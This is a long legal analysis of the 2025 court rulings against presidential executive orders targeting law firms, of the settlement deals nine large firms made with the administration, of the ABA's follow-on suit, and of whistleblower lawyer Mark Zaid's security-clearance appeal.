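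They also differed over a civil client's right to a chosen lawyer. Leon read *U.S. Department of Labor v. Triplett* (1990) as requiring proof that the restriction left clients unable to find another qualified lawyer, and WilmerHale's own complaint acknowledged that many similar firms existed. He upheld the Sixth Amendment claim because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gonzalez-Lopez* (2006) that criminal defendants have a right to the particular lawyer they want, however good the alternatives are. AliKhan found a Fifth Amendment violation simply because Susman Godfrey's civil clients would have to attend hearings and meetings without their chosen lawyers. She cited *Triplett* on other points but did not discuss Leon's reading of it. Bates thought these claims might be premature, since their strength could depend on guidance that agencies had not yet written.

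On separation of powers, Leon held that the authority to punish lawyers for abusing the courts belongs to judges. If Trump thought WilmerHale had behaved improperly in a lawsuit, he could have asked the court to sanction the firm. Leon was troubled that Trump or his government had been a party to many of the cases in question. AliKhan agreed, and added that no statute or constitutional power authorised a president to punish a firm for its clients, donations or speech. Her closing paragraph omits the separation-of-powers claim from those on which she entered judgment, apparently by oversight, since she had already written that she would grant it.

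WilmerHale's Spending Clause claim failed because the clause concerns conditions that Congress attaches to federal money, and Congress had not acted here. Susman Godfrey made a similar claim but did not pursue it in its request for judgment.

President George W. Bush appointed Bates and Leon, President Obama appointed Howell, and President Biden appointed AliKhan. Presidents of each party appointed two of the four judges who ruled against the orders, so partisan loyalty does not explain the result. But Trump appointed none of them, and all four applied the same appeals court's precedents, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how his appointees or the Supreme Court would rule. The two Bush appointees gave the firms somewhat less. Bates left most claims undecided and Leon rejected three, while Howell and AliKhan rejected none that they reached. Leon's opinion was also the angriest, with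 dozens of exclamation marks. Four judges are too few to tell whether party affected how much the firms won.

### Whether the firms had to show harm already suffered

The government told all three judges that any loss of clients was speculative. WilmerHale had the best answer, because at least one new client had ended its engagement over the order and several existing clients had paused work or declined to give the firm more. Federal contractors made up 21 of its 25 largest clients and brought in nearly $500 million in 2024, more than 30 percent of its revenue.

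Jenner could point to one incident in which Justice Department lawyers told a client not to bring its Jenner lawyers to a meeting on April 3. Officials reversed themselves after Bates's temporary order, but the client had already found other counsel for the meeting. Other clients said they would soon have to decide whether to stay with the firm. More than 40 percent of Jenner's revenue came from government contractors, subcontractors or their affiliates.

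Susman Godfrey had not identified any lost clients. AliKhan found this unsurprising, since she had blocked most of the order within a week. Clients were asking how the order would affect the firm's ability to represent them, and nearly twenty of them did business with the government or had affiliates that did.

None of the judges required a firm to lose business before it could sue. Bates held that contractors would predictably drop Jenner to keep their contracts, because they could hire plenty of other capable firms without that risk. He remarked that Trump had evidently expected Section 3 to cost Jenner money, though Trump's lawyers now argued that it might not. Bates and Leon also treated the pressure on the firms' speech as an existing injury. Leon compared the order to a sword hanging over WilmerHale and said he did not have to wait for it to fall.

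Jenner asked Bates to bar officials from ever using the accusations in Section 1 against it, as Howell had done for Perkins Coie. Bates sympathised, because even while complying with his temporary order, the attorney general and the budget director had "reserve[d] the right" to take further legal action against Jenner. But he refused because he saw no concrete threat. Once the operative sections were no longer in force, he considered Section 1 to be only the president's opinion, and any later use of it hypothetical. If an agency acts on those accusations in future, Jenner will have to bring a new case.

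### How the judges reviewed the clearances

A clearance suspension may affect only a few people at a firm. At Jenner, three employees held or were awaiting clearances because of military service. At least six others held them for the firm's work, and another was applying for one to defend someone pro bono in a federal criminal case. Two of the firm's current cases required access to classified information.

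The temporary orders did not cover the clearance sections, which therefore stayed in force for about two months at Jenner and WilmerHale and eleven weeks at Susman Godfrey. Bates noted that the Jenner section was already affecting lawyers' ability to represent criminal defendants.

In each case the government relied on *Lee*. All three judges answered, as Howell had, that *Lee* covered decisions about individuals and not the methods behind them. They differed in how much further reasoning they thought they needed.

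AliKhan needed less than the other two judges to hear the claim. It was enough that Susman Godfrey was challenging a blanket policy, which injured the firm whatever an agency might later decide about any one employee. On the merits, she found no national interest that the suspensions served. Like Howell, she noted that the Paul Weiss agreement had nothing to do with security. She also treated the lack of individual assessments as evidence of motive.

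Leon gave three reasons for hearing WilmerHale's challenge. First, the suspension was a blanket one. Second, he adopted Howell's point about the phrase "national interest", counting 27 uses of "national security" in *Lee* and none of "national interest". Third, J. William Leonard, the firm's expert on classification, could find no closer precedent than the removal of clearances from suspected Communist sympathisers during the Red Scare. This third reason is the weakest, because it shows that the order was unusual but not why a judge can more easily assess an unusual clearance decision.

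Bates acknowledged more openly than the other judges that Section 2 could be read either as a decision to revoke clearances, which *Lee* shields from review, or as a special process for revoking them, which a court can review. He chose the second reading because the order suspended everyone's clearances first and reviewed them later, which left no room for individual judgments. If courts could not hear such a case, he reasoned, a president could suspend the clearances of every Muslim, Catholic or disabled person. In May 2026, the government's lawyer told the appeals court that judges cannot review a revocation made for any reason, including race or religion, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026).

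Unlike the other two judges, Bates wrote that retaliation for speech "alone may not be enough" to make Section 2 unconstitutional, though he had no doubt that the section was retaliatory. Officials assessing someone's loyalty sometimes have to consider what that person says and believes, so a clearance process can lawfully take account of speech in ways that a contracting decision usually cannot. Jenner won because Bates could find no security concern at all. The government's only justification was that the firm had rehired Weissmann and praised him in public. Bates concluded from this and the Paul Weiss agreement that Trump was using clearances as leverage to change what lawyers said. He still acknowledged "some brief hesitation" about blocking the section.

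### How far the reasoning depends on the orders' wording

Three features of the text helped the firms: the phrase "national interest", the accusations in Section 1 and the instruction to suspend every clearance at the firm.

Replacing "national interest" with "national security" would probably not have saved the orders. It would have removed Leon's second reason and one of Bates's supporting points, but AliKhan did not rely on the distinction when she decided she could hear the case. Trump cited national security in Section 5, which covers buildings and official contacts, and none of the judges accepted the words without evidence. Section 5 is only a partial test, because *Egan* and *Lee* do not protect decisions about buildings, and a judge might defer more readily to the same words in a clearance section. The appeals judges also asked the government about the two phrases, according to Bloomberg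 Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*.

Deleting Section 1 would have weakened the firms' cases more, since it was their main evidence of motive. The accompanying fact sheets and Trump's public attacks on Mueller and Weissmann would still have been evidence of the same motive.

All three judges relied on the blanket instruction. Without it, they would have been reviewing decisions about individuals, and *Lee* would have applied much more directly.

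### If agencies had acted quietly

If Trump had signed no order against Jenner and agencies had instead sent each of its clearance holders a letter suspending access pending a review, the letters would not have had to give reasons, because Executive Order 12968 does not require them for a suspension. A lawyer who sued over such a letter would have been in much the same position as Jason Lee.

Jenner's best response would have been to prove that the letters were part of a single policy. If everyone at the firm lost access in the same week, including employees who held clearances only for military service, a judge might infer a common instruction. AliKhan's reasoning would help, because she treated the absence of individual assessments as a sign of retaliation. But if officials suspended three or four people over several months and left the others alone, that could look like routine administration,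 and the people affected might not realise that their cases were connected.

The firm would then have to prove motive. Trump's public attacks would still be evidence, but the government could say it had separate concerns about each person. To decide whether those concerns would have led to the same suspensions anyway, a judge would have to assess their merits, which is the kind of judgment *Egan* leaves to the agency. The suing firms could skip discovery because Trump had published his reasons, but here Jenner would need the clearance files and officials' private messages, which the government would almost certainly resist handing over. Under Bates's approach, Jenner would also have to show that there was no genuine security concern, even though the government would hold most of the relevant evidence.

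A quiet suspension of a few people's clearances would therefore probably have survived in court, if anyone had sued at all. The existing opinions contain an argument against it, but that argument depends on evidence of a hidden policy.

The law on contracts is more favourable to a firm in that position, because *Egan* does not apply. Both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* concerned informal pressure, and an official who privately urged a contractor to drop Jenner could violate the First Amendment without signing anything. Such a violation would be harder to prove. WilmerHale could show that an agency had emailed a contractor on March 28 to ask about its business with the firm. A phone call leaves less evidence, and a client that changes lawyers after such a call has little reason to testify while it still wants government work.

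Acting quietly would also have achieved less. Other large firms made deals because they had seen what Trump did to Perkins Coie and Paul Weiss, so he had to act publicly to intimidate the whole profession. Acting publicly also gave the firms that sued most of the evidence they needed. These rulings would do much less to stop an official who only wants to remove one company's people from classified work, because that official doesn't need publicity.

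## Paul Weiss and the eight other firms that made deals

When Trump signed his order against Paul Weiss on March 14, 2025, the firm had good reason to think it would win in court. Two days earlier Judge Howell had blocked most of the nearly identical Perkins Coie order, and Paul Weiss mentioned her ruling in its first public response. Its lawyers drafted a lawsuit, but on March 20 the firm made a deal instead of filing it. Over the next three weeks eight more large firms made deals, although Trump had signed no order against any of them.

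### The order and its withdrawal

In the White House's *Addressing Risks from Paul Weiss*, Trump objected to a pro bono lawsuit that one of the firm's partners brought in 2021 for the District of Columbia's attorney general against people accused of taking part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He didn't name the partner, Jeannie Rhee, a former prosecutor on Robert Mueller's team. His longest complaint was about Mark Pomerantz, who had left Paul Weiss to help the Manhattan district attorney investigate Trump and later argued publicly for a prosecution. Trump also accused the firm of racial discrimination, and added that nearly every other large firm made decisions the same way.

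The sanctions were the same as those in the Perkins Coie order, except that Trump also suspended any clearance held by Pomerantz, who no longer worked at the firm. Agencies had 30 days to report on contractors that used Paul Weiss.

Brad Karp, then chairman of Paul Weiss, met Trump at the White House on March 19, 2025. Trump announced an agreement the next day and revoked his order against the firm on March 21. The revocation order, the White House's *Addressing Remedial Action by Paul Weiss* (2025), states that the firm had "acknowledged the wrongdoing" of Pomerantz. According to the order, the firm also agreed to stay politically neutral in choosing clients and hiring lawyers, replace its diversity policies with merit-based hiring, and take free cases from across the political spectrum. It would give the equivalent of $40 million in free legal work during Trump's term to causes such as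 helping veterans, fairness in the justice system and combating antisemitism.

The firm described a more limited agreement. The New York Times reported that week that the copy Karp sent his lawyers did not mention diversity, equity and inclusion. Pomerantz denied any wrongdoing. Karp told staff that the administration would not choose or approve the firm's cases, and that he could not ethically have agreed to let it. When Democrats in Congress asked about the terms, the firm's April 14 reply, quoted by Capitol Releases, mentioned only the $40 million over four years and the three causes.

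Paul Weiss later also did free work for the Commerce Department, according to press reports that the lawmakers cited. JD Journal reported the firm's response that work for the government, paid or free, would not count towards the $40 million. If so, the free work for the administration went beyond what either published version of the deal included.

### Why Paul Weiss did not sue

Karp explained the decision in an email to the firm on March 23. He wrote that the order could easily have destroyed Paul Weiss, because it threatened clients with losing their government contracts and access to officials. Some clients had already said they would have to leave, even though they wanted to stay. He had hoped other large firms would defend Paul Weiss, but learned that some were courting its clients and trying to recruit its lawyers. An injunction would have stopped agencies from enforcing the order,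 but Karp thought clients would still have seen the firm as out of favour with the administration.

Karp had an obvious interest in saying the alternative was ruin. Still, his account fits the experience of Perkins Coie, which began losing clients within hours, and the way large law firms work. Their main asset is their lawyers' relationships with clients, and a partner who leaves can often take clients along. After a few departures, the remaining partners have to cover the same rent and salaries from less income, which gives them a reason to leave too. Paul Weiss also earned much of its money from mergers and other corporate deals, many of which need federal approval. Those clients might worry about annoying officials long after a judge had struck down the order.

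Critics thought the firm had given up a winning case. The technology news site Techdirt stressed in *Paul Weiss's Shameful Surrender Makes Every Lawyer There Complicit* (2025) that Perkins Coie had won its court order only days before. That is a fair point about the law, but Karp had claimed that winning would not bring the clients back, not that he expected to lose.

### The eight deals that followed

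Skadden settled on March 28, the same day that Jenner and WilmerHale sued. Willkie Farr & Gallagher and Milbank followed in the first days of April. Trump announced the last five deals on April 11, four of them for $125 million each, as reported in *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025). In return for their promises, the eight firms avoided an order like the one against Paul Weiss.

| Firm | Date in 2025 | Free legal work promised | Other promises | What the firm received |
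|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Weiss | March 20 | $40 million | By the White House account, political neutrality and an end to diversity policies | Withdrawal of the order against it |
| Skadden | March 28 | $100 million | Changes to hiring and personnel policies | No order; end of the EEOC inquiry |
| Willkie Farr & Gallagher | April 1 | $100 million | Changes to hiring and personnel policies | No order |
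| Milbank | April 2 | $100 million | Merit-based hiring | No order |
| Kirkland & Ellis | April 11 | $125 million | Disavowal of "illegal" diversity policies | No order; withdrawal of the EEOC letter |
| Latham & Watkins | April 11 | $125 million | Same as Kirkland | Same as Kirkland |
| Simpson Thacher | April 11 | $125 million | Same as Kirkland | Same as Kirkland |
| A&O Shearman | April 11 | $125 million | Same as Kirkland | Same as Kirkland |
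| Cadwalader | April 11 | $100 million | Disavowal of "illegal" diversity policies | No order |

The promises add up to $940 million, so the "nearly $1 billion" cited by the watchdog group American Oversight (2025) and many news reports is a fair rounding. The firms promised lawyers' time valued at that amount, not cash. Kirkland has valued 6,491 hours of its free work for the government at $11.8 million, or about $1,800 an hour. At that rate, its $125 million promise comes to roughly 69,000 hours. Kirkland had previously given more than 38,000 free hours to a single lawsuit over segregation in Maryland's public universities, according to an ethics complaint against the firm by the advocacy group Free Speech For People (2026). Its promise is therefore less than twice the work it did on that case, which lasted 12 years.

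Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, negotiated the deals but held no government job. The Times saw text messages in which he pressed Mark Filip, a Kirkland partner, and asked about the firm's large trade practice. Filip asked him to call. Kirkland hired the lobbying firm Ballard Partners and the lawyer William Burck to help it negotiate, and used the Paul Weiss deal as a blueprint, according to a letter it sent to Congress in November 2026. Raw Story's *'Implicit or overt threats'* (2026) summarises both the messages and the letter.

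### What the employment commission's letters added

Six of the eight firms had also received letters about their hiring from the EEOC's acting chair, who wrote to 20 firms on March 17. The letters gave the administration something to offer firms it had not yet punished. In a letter to Kirkland, Blumenthal and Raskin (2025), two senior Democrats on congressional oversight panels, noted that the commission would withdraw its inquiry into the firm and pursue no claims.

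Howell later questioned the legal basis for the inquiry into Perkins Coie, but the letters still put firms in a difficult position. Answering would give years of hiring data to an agency looking for violations, and refusing might draw attention while Trump was choosing his next target.

The threat of an executive order was common to all the deals and probably mattered more than the letters. Fourteen of the 20 firms that received a letter never settled, and Willkie and Cadwalader settled without having received one, so the letters alone did not produce the deals.

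### The choice between suing and settling

By April 11, a large firm could predict fairly well how a court would rule. Judges Howell, Bates and Leon had all issued temporary orders against the government, and no judge had ruled for it. Doubt about the law therefore doesn't explain the last five deals.

The revenue the firms could have lost explains the deals better. Federal contractors among WilmerHale's 25 largest clients paid the firm nearly $500 million in 2024. A similar firm that lost a fifth of that business for one year would lose about $100 million. Willkie, Skadden and Milbank each promised $100 million, but in free legal work valued at full hourly rates and spread over several years. Their lawyers would have spent some of that time on free work anyway. A firm that sued and won still could not recover the fees it had lost.

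Rivals made it more expensive for a targeted firm to fight. Contractors would have had less reason to leave the firm if no other large firm had been willing to take them as clients, but each rival gained by doing so. A firm that sued was also paying for a precedent that would protect its competitors, including those recruiting its partners. The large firms might all have done better by resisting together, but none could be sure the others would resist.

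Unlike Paul Weiss, the eight other firms had no order to challenge yet, and a judge would probably have found a lawsuit premature. Their alternative to a deal was to refuse and wait, as most large firms did. Trump signed no further order of this kind after April 11. Some of the eight would probably have avoided an order without making a deal, although they had no way to know it then.

The firms that sued did not suffer the feared collapse. Perkins Coie had warned early on that it could become insolvent, but it survived and in November 2025 agreed to merge with Ashurst, an international firm. Their survival doesn't prove that Karp was wrong about Paul Weiss, because the firms that sued may have been the ones best able to withstand a fight.

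The firms that settled have mostly prospered too. Legal journalist David Lat said in the summer of 2026 that they had not fared badly (recounted in Masnick 2026, a Techdirt commentary). But Paul Weiss lost some of its best-known trial lawyers. Rhee, Karen Dunn and two other partners left in May 2025 to start their own firm, and Damian Williams, formerly the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, moved to Jenner soon afterwards. Dunn's group did not mention the deal when it left, so the timing is the main evidence of a connection.

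### What the firms have delivered

Trump and the firms disagreed from the start about who would choose the work. On April 10, 2025, he told reporters he might use the firms in tariff talks. On April 28, he ordered the attorney general to arrange legal help, including free help from private lawyers, for police officers accused of wrongdoing.

Willkie, Skadden and Simpson Thacher told members of Congress on May 8 that they kept full control over their cases and had promised no free work beyond what they already did, according to the Office of Representative Min's *Further Clarification Requested regarding Willkie Farr & Gallagher's LLP Agreement* (2025). In another letter, quoted in AlterNet's *'Complete independence'*, a settling firm wrote that its agreement did not permit the administration to decide which clients it took.

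If the firms were right, they had secured their safety by agreeing to do work they would have done anyway. By August 2025 some had done much more under their deals than others, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power.

Kirkland has since given the only detailed account. In April 2025 it told Congress it would continue to serve "a wide range of underserved populations" on a non-partisan basis. Blumenthal, Raskin and Schiff (2025) wrote to the firm that within months it was reportedly advising the Commerce Department on at least two trade agreements. In its letter to Congress of November 5, 2026, summarised by Raw Story, Kirkland said its 6,491 hours of free government work had gone to the Postal Service, the departments of Commerce and Defense, a federal development finance agency, and an investment entity linked to the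 trade agreement with Japan. Over the 19 months since Kirkland settled, that is roughly the workload of two full-time lawyers.

Kirkland also estimated that it had done $18.7 million of free work for outside clients in the causes Trump had named, according to Marc Elias in *Big Law sold out to save itself*. Elias, a harsh critic of the deals, once led the Perkins Coie team that Trump attacked. If both kinds of work count, Kirkland has delivered about $30.5 million, a quarter of its promise.

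Kirkland refused to work on the census, the renaming of the Kennedy Center or a Postal Service plan for mail ballots. It also declined to represent a veterans' group that supported Trump's planned triumphal arch. Scripps News' *Trump unsuccessfully pressured law firms to work for free* (2026) reported that Trump had tried and failed to get free help with his building projects in Washington. Kirkland's refusals are the best evidence for its claim that it kept its freedom to choose.

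The firm's other claim, that it would have considered the same free work without any agreement, is less convincing. In an October 2025 reply to the lawmakers, Neil Eggleston, a Kirkland partner and former White House counsel to President Obama, wrote that the firm did its unpaid work for agencies "pursuant to the Agreement" (Eggleston, 2025).

Nobody outside the other settling firms knows how much work they have done. American Oversight sued the Commerce and Justice Departments in December 2025 for their records of the deals. On November 19, 2026, three Democratic lawmakers asked nine other firms for records of any requests for free or discounted work, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). At least one of the nine had not settled. In the House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *After One Law Firm Reveals Being Coerced into Providing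 $11.8 Million* (2026), the lawmakers accuse all nine of stonewalling.

### Whether the deals broke the law

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Adam Schiff and Representative Jamie Raskin made the fullest legal case against the deals in a March 2, 2026, letter to Kirkland (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). They cited the Antideficiency Act, which bars federal officials from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies. Without such a rule, an agency could use donated labour to do things Congress had refused to fund.

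Kirkland replied that the Act does not cover free services both sides have agreed on, and that it governs officials, not private firms. Officials have long read the ban as aimed at unrequested work that might lead to a bill later, so the firm's defense is probably sound. Zachary Price, a law professor, accepted that the Act has exceptions but thought the arrangement violated its spirit. That criticism is harder to answer, since the administration did get millions of dollars' worth of legal help without asking Congress for the money.

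The lawmakers also called the deal a possible bribe. They argued that Kirkland gave the government something valuable, and in return Trump signed no order against the firm and the EEOC dropped its inquiry. They compared it to a contractor offering free goods to avoid debarment. Kirkland denies any exchange. The accusation is also hard to reconcile with the lawmakers' own view that Trump coerced the firm, because bribery requires corrupt intent and Kirkland was trying to avoid an unlawful punishment. The facts they cite support a stronger case against the officials who made the threats than against Kirkland.

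The complaint about conflicts of interest has more practical force. Under the bar's ethics rules, a lawyer whose duties to one client might limit their work for another generally needs informed consent to continue, and an agency that gets free legal advice is still a client. In May 2025 the deputy attorney general announced that the Justice Department would not engage private lawyers who were directly opposing the United States. He treated a conflict with one part of the government as a conflict with the whole executive branch. A firm that advises the Commerce Department for free may therefore find it hard to sue any other department.

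Skadden faced questions of this kind in July 2026. A newly unsealed complaint revealed that it had advised Intel on the deal that gave the government a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker, according to *Schiff, Blumenthal & Raskin Demand Answers from Big Law Firm* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The Commerce Department was on the other side of the deal, and Skadden was reportedly advising it on different matters at the time. Clients can often consent to such arrangements, so the overlap does not prove a violation. The lawmakers said Skadden's three-sentence reply was "not going to cut it", according to Law360's *Dems Slam Skadden's 'Nothing To See Here' Trump Deal Reply*.

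### The Bar Association's suit and the July subpoenas

In June 2025 the American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national organisation of lawyers, sued over the campaign as a whole, arguing that the administration has a policy of intimidating law firms and that the separate orders are only examples of it. If the ABA wins, the judgment could help firms that Trump has never named, which are not covered by the four suing firms' judgments. The suit could also produce evidence through discovery, which the four firms went without when they won their cases. The ABA has asked for the government's communications involving Epshteyn, and the Justice Department has asked the judge to reject the request.

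In July 2026 the department subpoenaed the firms for the same material. The Times, as quoted by Masnick, listed the nine firms that settled and the four that sued, while LawFuel's *Trump DOJ Subpoenas 14 Big Law Firms in ABA Fight* (2026) counted 14 firms. The department wanted the firms' communications with Epshteyn and any discussion of how the White House carried out, enforced or monitored the deals. Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight* reported that the department also wanted to question the firms' leaders under oath. People familiar with the matter told the Times that the department aimed to put those leaders under the same pressure the ABA had put on Epshteyn.

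The firms that had sued had little more to lose by opposing the subpoenas. But sixteen months after the first deal, some of the settling firms feared that Trump would respond to any opposition with an executive order, according to one of the Times's sources. They hired Washington lawyers to advise them.

The department also tried to remove Susman Godfrey as the ABA's lawyers, arguing that the firm's attorneys might have to testify about the facts, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. Courts restrict lawyers from acting as both advocate and witness, but applying that rule here would have meant that Trump's targeting of the firm disqualified it from helping others challenge the same policy. The ABA called the request another attempt at intimidation.

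The parties to the case were still gathering evidence in late October 2026. The ABA told the judge that Epshteyn had avoided the people trying to deliver its subpoenas, and asked for permission to serve him another way, according to Law360's *Trump Adviser Ducking Service In Exec Orders Suit, ABA Says*.

### Why the firms did not withdraw from the deals

After the courts ruled against all four orders, the settling firms could have announced that their promises were void, and they had a reasonable legal argument for doing so. Kirkland says the only written statement of its terms was Trump's social media post announcing the $125 million. Representative Dave Min and four colleagues pointed out that a contract requires a "meeting of the minds", and that Trump and the firms described different bargains. They urged the firms to contradict him publicly, and warned that a court might treat continued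 silence as agreement with his version. A judge might also refuse to enforce a promise that a firm made to escape an unconstitutional punishment.

Trump could enforce the deals by signing the orders he had held back, which was always a greater danger to the firms than a lawsuit. Paul Weiss could not rely on the revocation order to stop him because, under a standard clause, that order creates no rights enforceable against the government. The judgments for the four firms that sued covered only the orders against those firms. A settling firm that withdrew and then received an order would probably have won its own case, but only after the same weeks of client losses it had settled to avoid in 2025. The government's appeals also meant the precedents might not last.

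The firms had little to gain by taking that risk. They could fill much of the quota with work they already did and refuse requests they disliked. Staying quiet let each firm interpret the deal its own way without disputing Trump's interpretation.

Hogan Lovells has come closest to openly breaking one of the deals. It merged with Cadwalader in 2026 and maintains that Cadwalader's $100 million promise does not bind the combined firm. If the White House does not object, other firms may conclude that the promises are less binding than they look.

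### Whether large firms now avoid cases against the government

The deals were evidence of fear, and the judges treated them as such. Judge Howell also questioned whether the firms that settled could still represent clients vigorously against the government.

Later reports, including Lat's, suggest that many large firms have mostly stayed out of court challenges to Trump's policies. Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026) quotes an October 31, 2026, Times article reporting that the firms that settled were on the sidelines. Norm Eisen, who has organised many of the lawsuits against Trump, used to call Karp early when he needed free legal help. Elias, whose own firm specialises in election law, writes that large firms were "nowhere to be found" when Trump attacked voting rules.

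Elias and Eisen both oppose the administration. Neither the Times's reporting nor Lat's establishes how much of the change the deals caused, and large firms have other reasons to avoid these cases, such as corporate clients who want good relations with the government. Lat's finding also covers firms that made no deal, which suggests that the threat of an order deters firms whether or not they have promised anything. The conflict rules may be a further obstacle for firms that now advise agencies.

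A count of each firm's cases against successive administrations, like the one Judge Leon had for WilmerHale, would be better evidence. Counts for the nine settling firms before and after the spring of 2025 would show how far they had retreated from such cases. Comparing them with large firms that neither sued nor settled would help separate the effect of the deals from that of the wider fear among law firms.

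## Mark Zaid's clearance and the appeal over whether courts may review a revocation

The law firms won on clearances largely because Trump had suspended the clearances of everyone at a firm. Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers, could not make that argument because Trump named him personally. His case is therefore much closer to *Lee v. Garland*, in which the D.C. Circuit barred constitutional challenges to the revocation of an individual's clearance. The same three appeals judges heard the government's appeals against Zaid and the four firms on May 14, 2026. They had apparently not ruled by November 5, 2026, when Michaels described the firms' cases as still on appeal.

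### The memorandum and the lawsuit

Zaid has represented federal employees, contractors and whistleblowers for more than three decades. One client was the intelligence whistleblower whose disclosures led to Trump's first impeachment. Many of his cases involve classified information, and he cannot handle those cases without access to it.

A news outlet reported in February 2025 that Trump planned to revoke Zaid's clearance, according to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). In March the director of national intelligence announced on social media that she had revoked it. On March 22 Trump signed a memorandum naming Zaid and 14 others, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Letitia James, New York's attorney general. He wrote that their access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest", the phrase that had caused trouble for the government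 in the law firm cases. He told every agency head to revoke any active clearances the 15 held and end their access immediately. The memorandum contained no separate reason for anyone on the list.

Zaid sued on May 5, 2025, claiming retaliation, a denial of due process and a violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how federal agencies make decisions. He also asked for a hearing to clear his name. The government moved to dismiss, arguing that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance.

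In October Zaid proposed moving straight to a final judgment, as the law firms had done. The government objected, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, so Judge Amir Ali ruled only on a preliminary injunction, which protects a plaintiff while the case continues. Zaid had to show that he was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm without it. If he wins the appeal, his case will go back to Ali, whereas the law firms already have final judgments.

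### Judge Ali's ruling and its limits

Ali, a Biden appointee, ruled for Zaid on December 23, 2025. He said the case was about "retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025).

Judge Ali held that he could hear the case because Zaid was challenging how the government revoked his clearance. Nobody had assessed Zaid individually, so Ali could rule on the lack of an assessment without making one himself. The ruling extends Judge Howell's reasoning about the clearance holders at Perkins Coie to one named person.

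On the merits, Ali found that the revocation was probably retaliation for Zaid's work for clients opposed to the government. He also found that the government had probably violated Zaid's right to due process, because it had cut him off from his chosen profession and publicly suggested that he was disloyal without giving him any chance to respond. He thought the revocation also interfered with the right of Zaid's clients to choose their lawyer.

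The injunction stopped agencies from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid but did not cover the other 14 people on the list. Agencies could still suspend or revoke his clearance for reasons unrelated to the memorandum, as long as they followed their normal procedures.

The government appealed on January 6, 2026. The next day it told Ali that it would obey the injunction, but left open the possibility that intelligence agencies would try to revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* (Foretek, 2026). Zaid regained full access that month.

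Zaid's victory would protect him much less if an agency reviewed his case individually before revoking his clearance again. If the agency accused him of mishandling a document, sent him its reasons and rejected his reply, he would have received the individual assessment that Ali found missing. He could argue that the accusation was a pretext for enforcing the memorandum, but the government would answer that only the agency may judge whether the accusation justifies revocation, and *Lee* would strongly support that answer.

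### How far *Egan* reaches

Thomas Egan's case concerned the powers Congress had given an administrative board, and he brought no constitutional claim to the Supreme Court. But in ruling against him, the Court also wrote that the president's authority over classified information comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and does not depend on Congress. Those who read the decision broadly rely on that passage, while those who favor a narrow reading point out that the Court decided only a question about a statute.

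*Lee* is the strongest authority for the broad reading. Jason Lee, the FBI officer who failed his polygraph tests, alleged discrimination and retaliation, but the D.C. Circuit held that his constitutional claims raised a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or that judges have no workable standard for deciding.

In Zaid's appeal, the government argues that judges lack such a standard however a plaintiff frames the claim. It also argues that nobody is legally entitled to a clearance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*. The second argument targets the due process ruling, since a person who had no right to something may have no right to a hearing before losing it. Ali avoided this problem by relying on Zaid's interest in his profession and reputation rather than a right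 to the clearance.

Zaid's best Supreme Court precedent is *Webster v. Doe*, decided less than four months after *Egan*. After a CIA technician told the agency he was gay, its director dismissed him under a law that allowed any dismissal the director thought advisable for the country. The Court held that the technician could not argue that the director had misused this discretion, but could bring constitutional claims. It reasoned that judges should not read a law as barring such claims unless Congress had made that intent very clear, and that a trial judge could limit the evidence the CIA had to reveal.

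*Webster* shows that national security does not automatically keep a constitutional claim out of court. But the technician in that case was challenging his dismissal, and the Court was deciding whether Congress had barred review. In Zaid's case, the government argues that the Constitution itself bars review, so the lack of a clear statement from Congress is a less complete answer to its argument.

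*Greenberg*, the 1993 D.C. Circuit decision that Howell cited, is closer to Zaid's case in one respect, because it concerned clearances. Unions challenged a Defense Department questionnaire that asked clearance holders about matters such as drug use, arrests and mental health. The court agreed to consider whether the questionnaire was constitutional but found that the unions had not shown they were likely to succeed. The case helps Zaid less than it helps the firms, because the questionnaire applied to many people and nobody was asking the court to restore a particular person's access.

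A panel of the D.C. Circuit must follow the court's earlier decisions, so the three judges hearing the appeal must either apply *Lee* or explain why it does not cover Zaid's case. Only the full court or the Supreme Court could overrule it.

In April 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, took a slightly narrower view of *Egan*. It ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said officials had stalled his clearance in retaliation for disability complaints. But it held that *Egan* limits what judges may review without removing their jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). A party can forfeit most non-jurisdictional defences, so that reading could help a plaintiff when the government fails to raise *Egan* in time, though the government has raised it in every case discussed here.

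### Judging a person, a procedure or a motive

Under *Egan*, the agency decides whether someone is a security risk. Suppose an agency revokes an engineer's clearance because her brother works for a foreign government. A judge would need to know a great deal about the brother, the foreign government and the engineer's work to make that decision.

It is much easier for a judge to decide whether the agency gave the engineer its reasons and let her reply, because the file usually shows this. Courts reviewed clearance procedures long before *Egan*. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, a defence contractor's executive who had lost his clearance and his job partly because of statements by informants he could not question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised such a procedure. President Eisenhower responded with the 1960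 order that still gives contractors' employees a hearing.

*Greene* is of limited help to Zaid because Trump personally authorised the revocation. At the May argument, Justice Department lawyer Abhishek Kambli said that a president is not bound by the substance of an existing executive order, Bloomberg Government reported. If Kambli is right, Zaid cannot win just by showing that Trump ignored Executive Order 12968, and must show that the Constitution required some process regardless of what the order provided.

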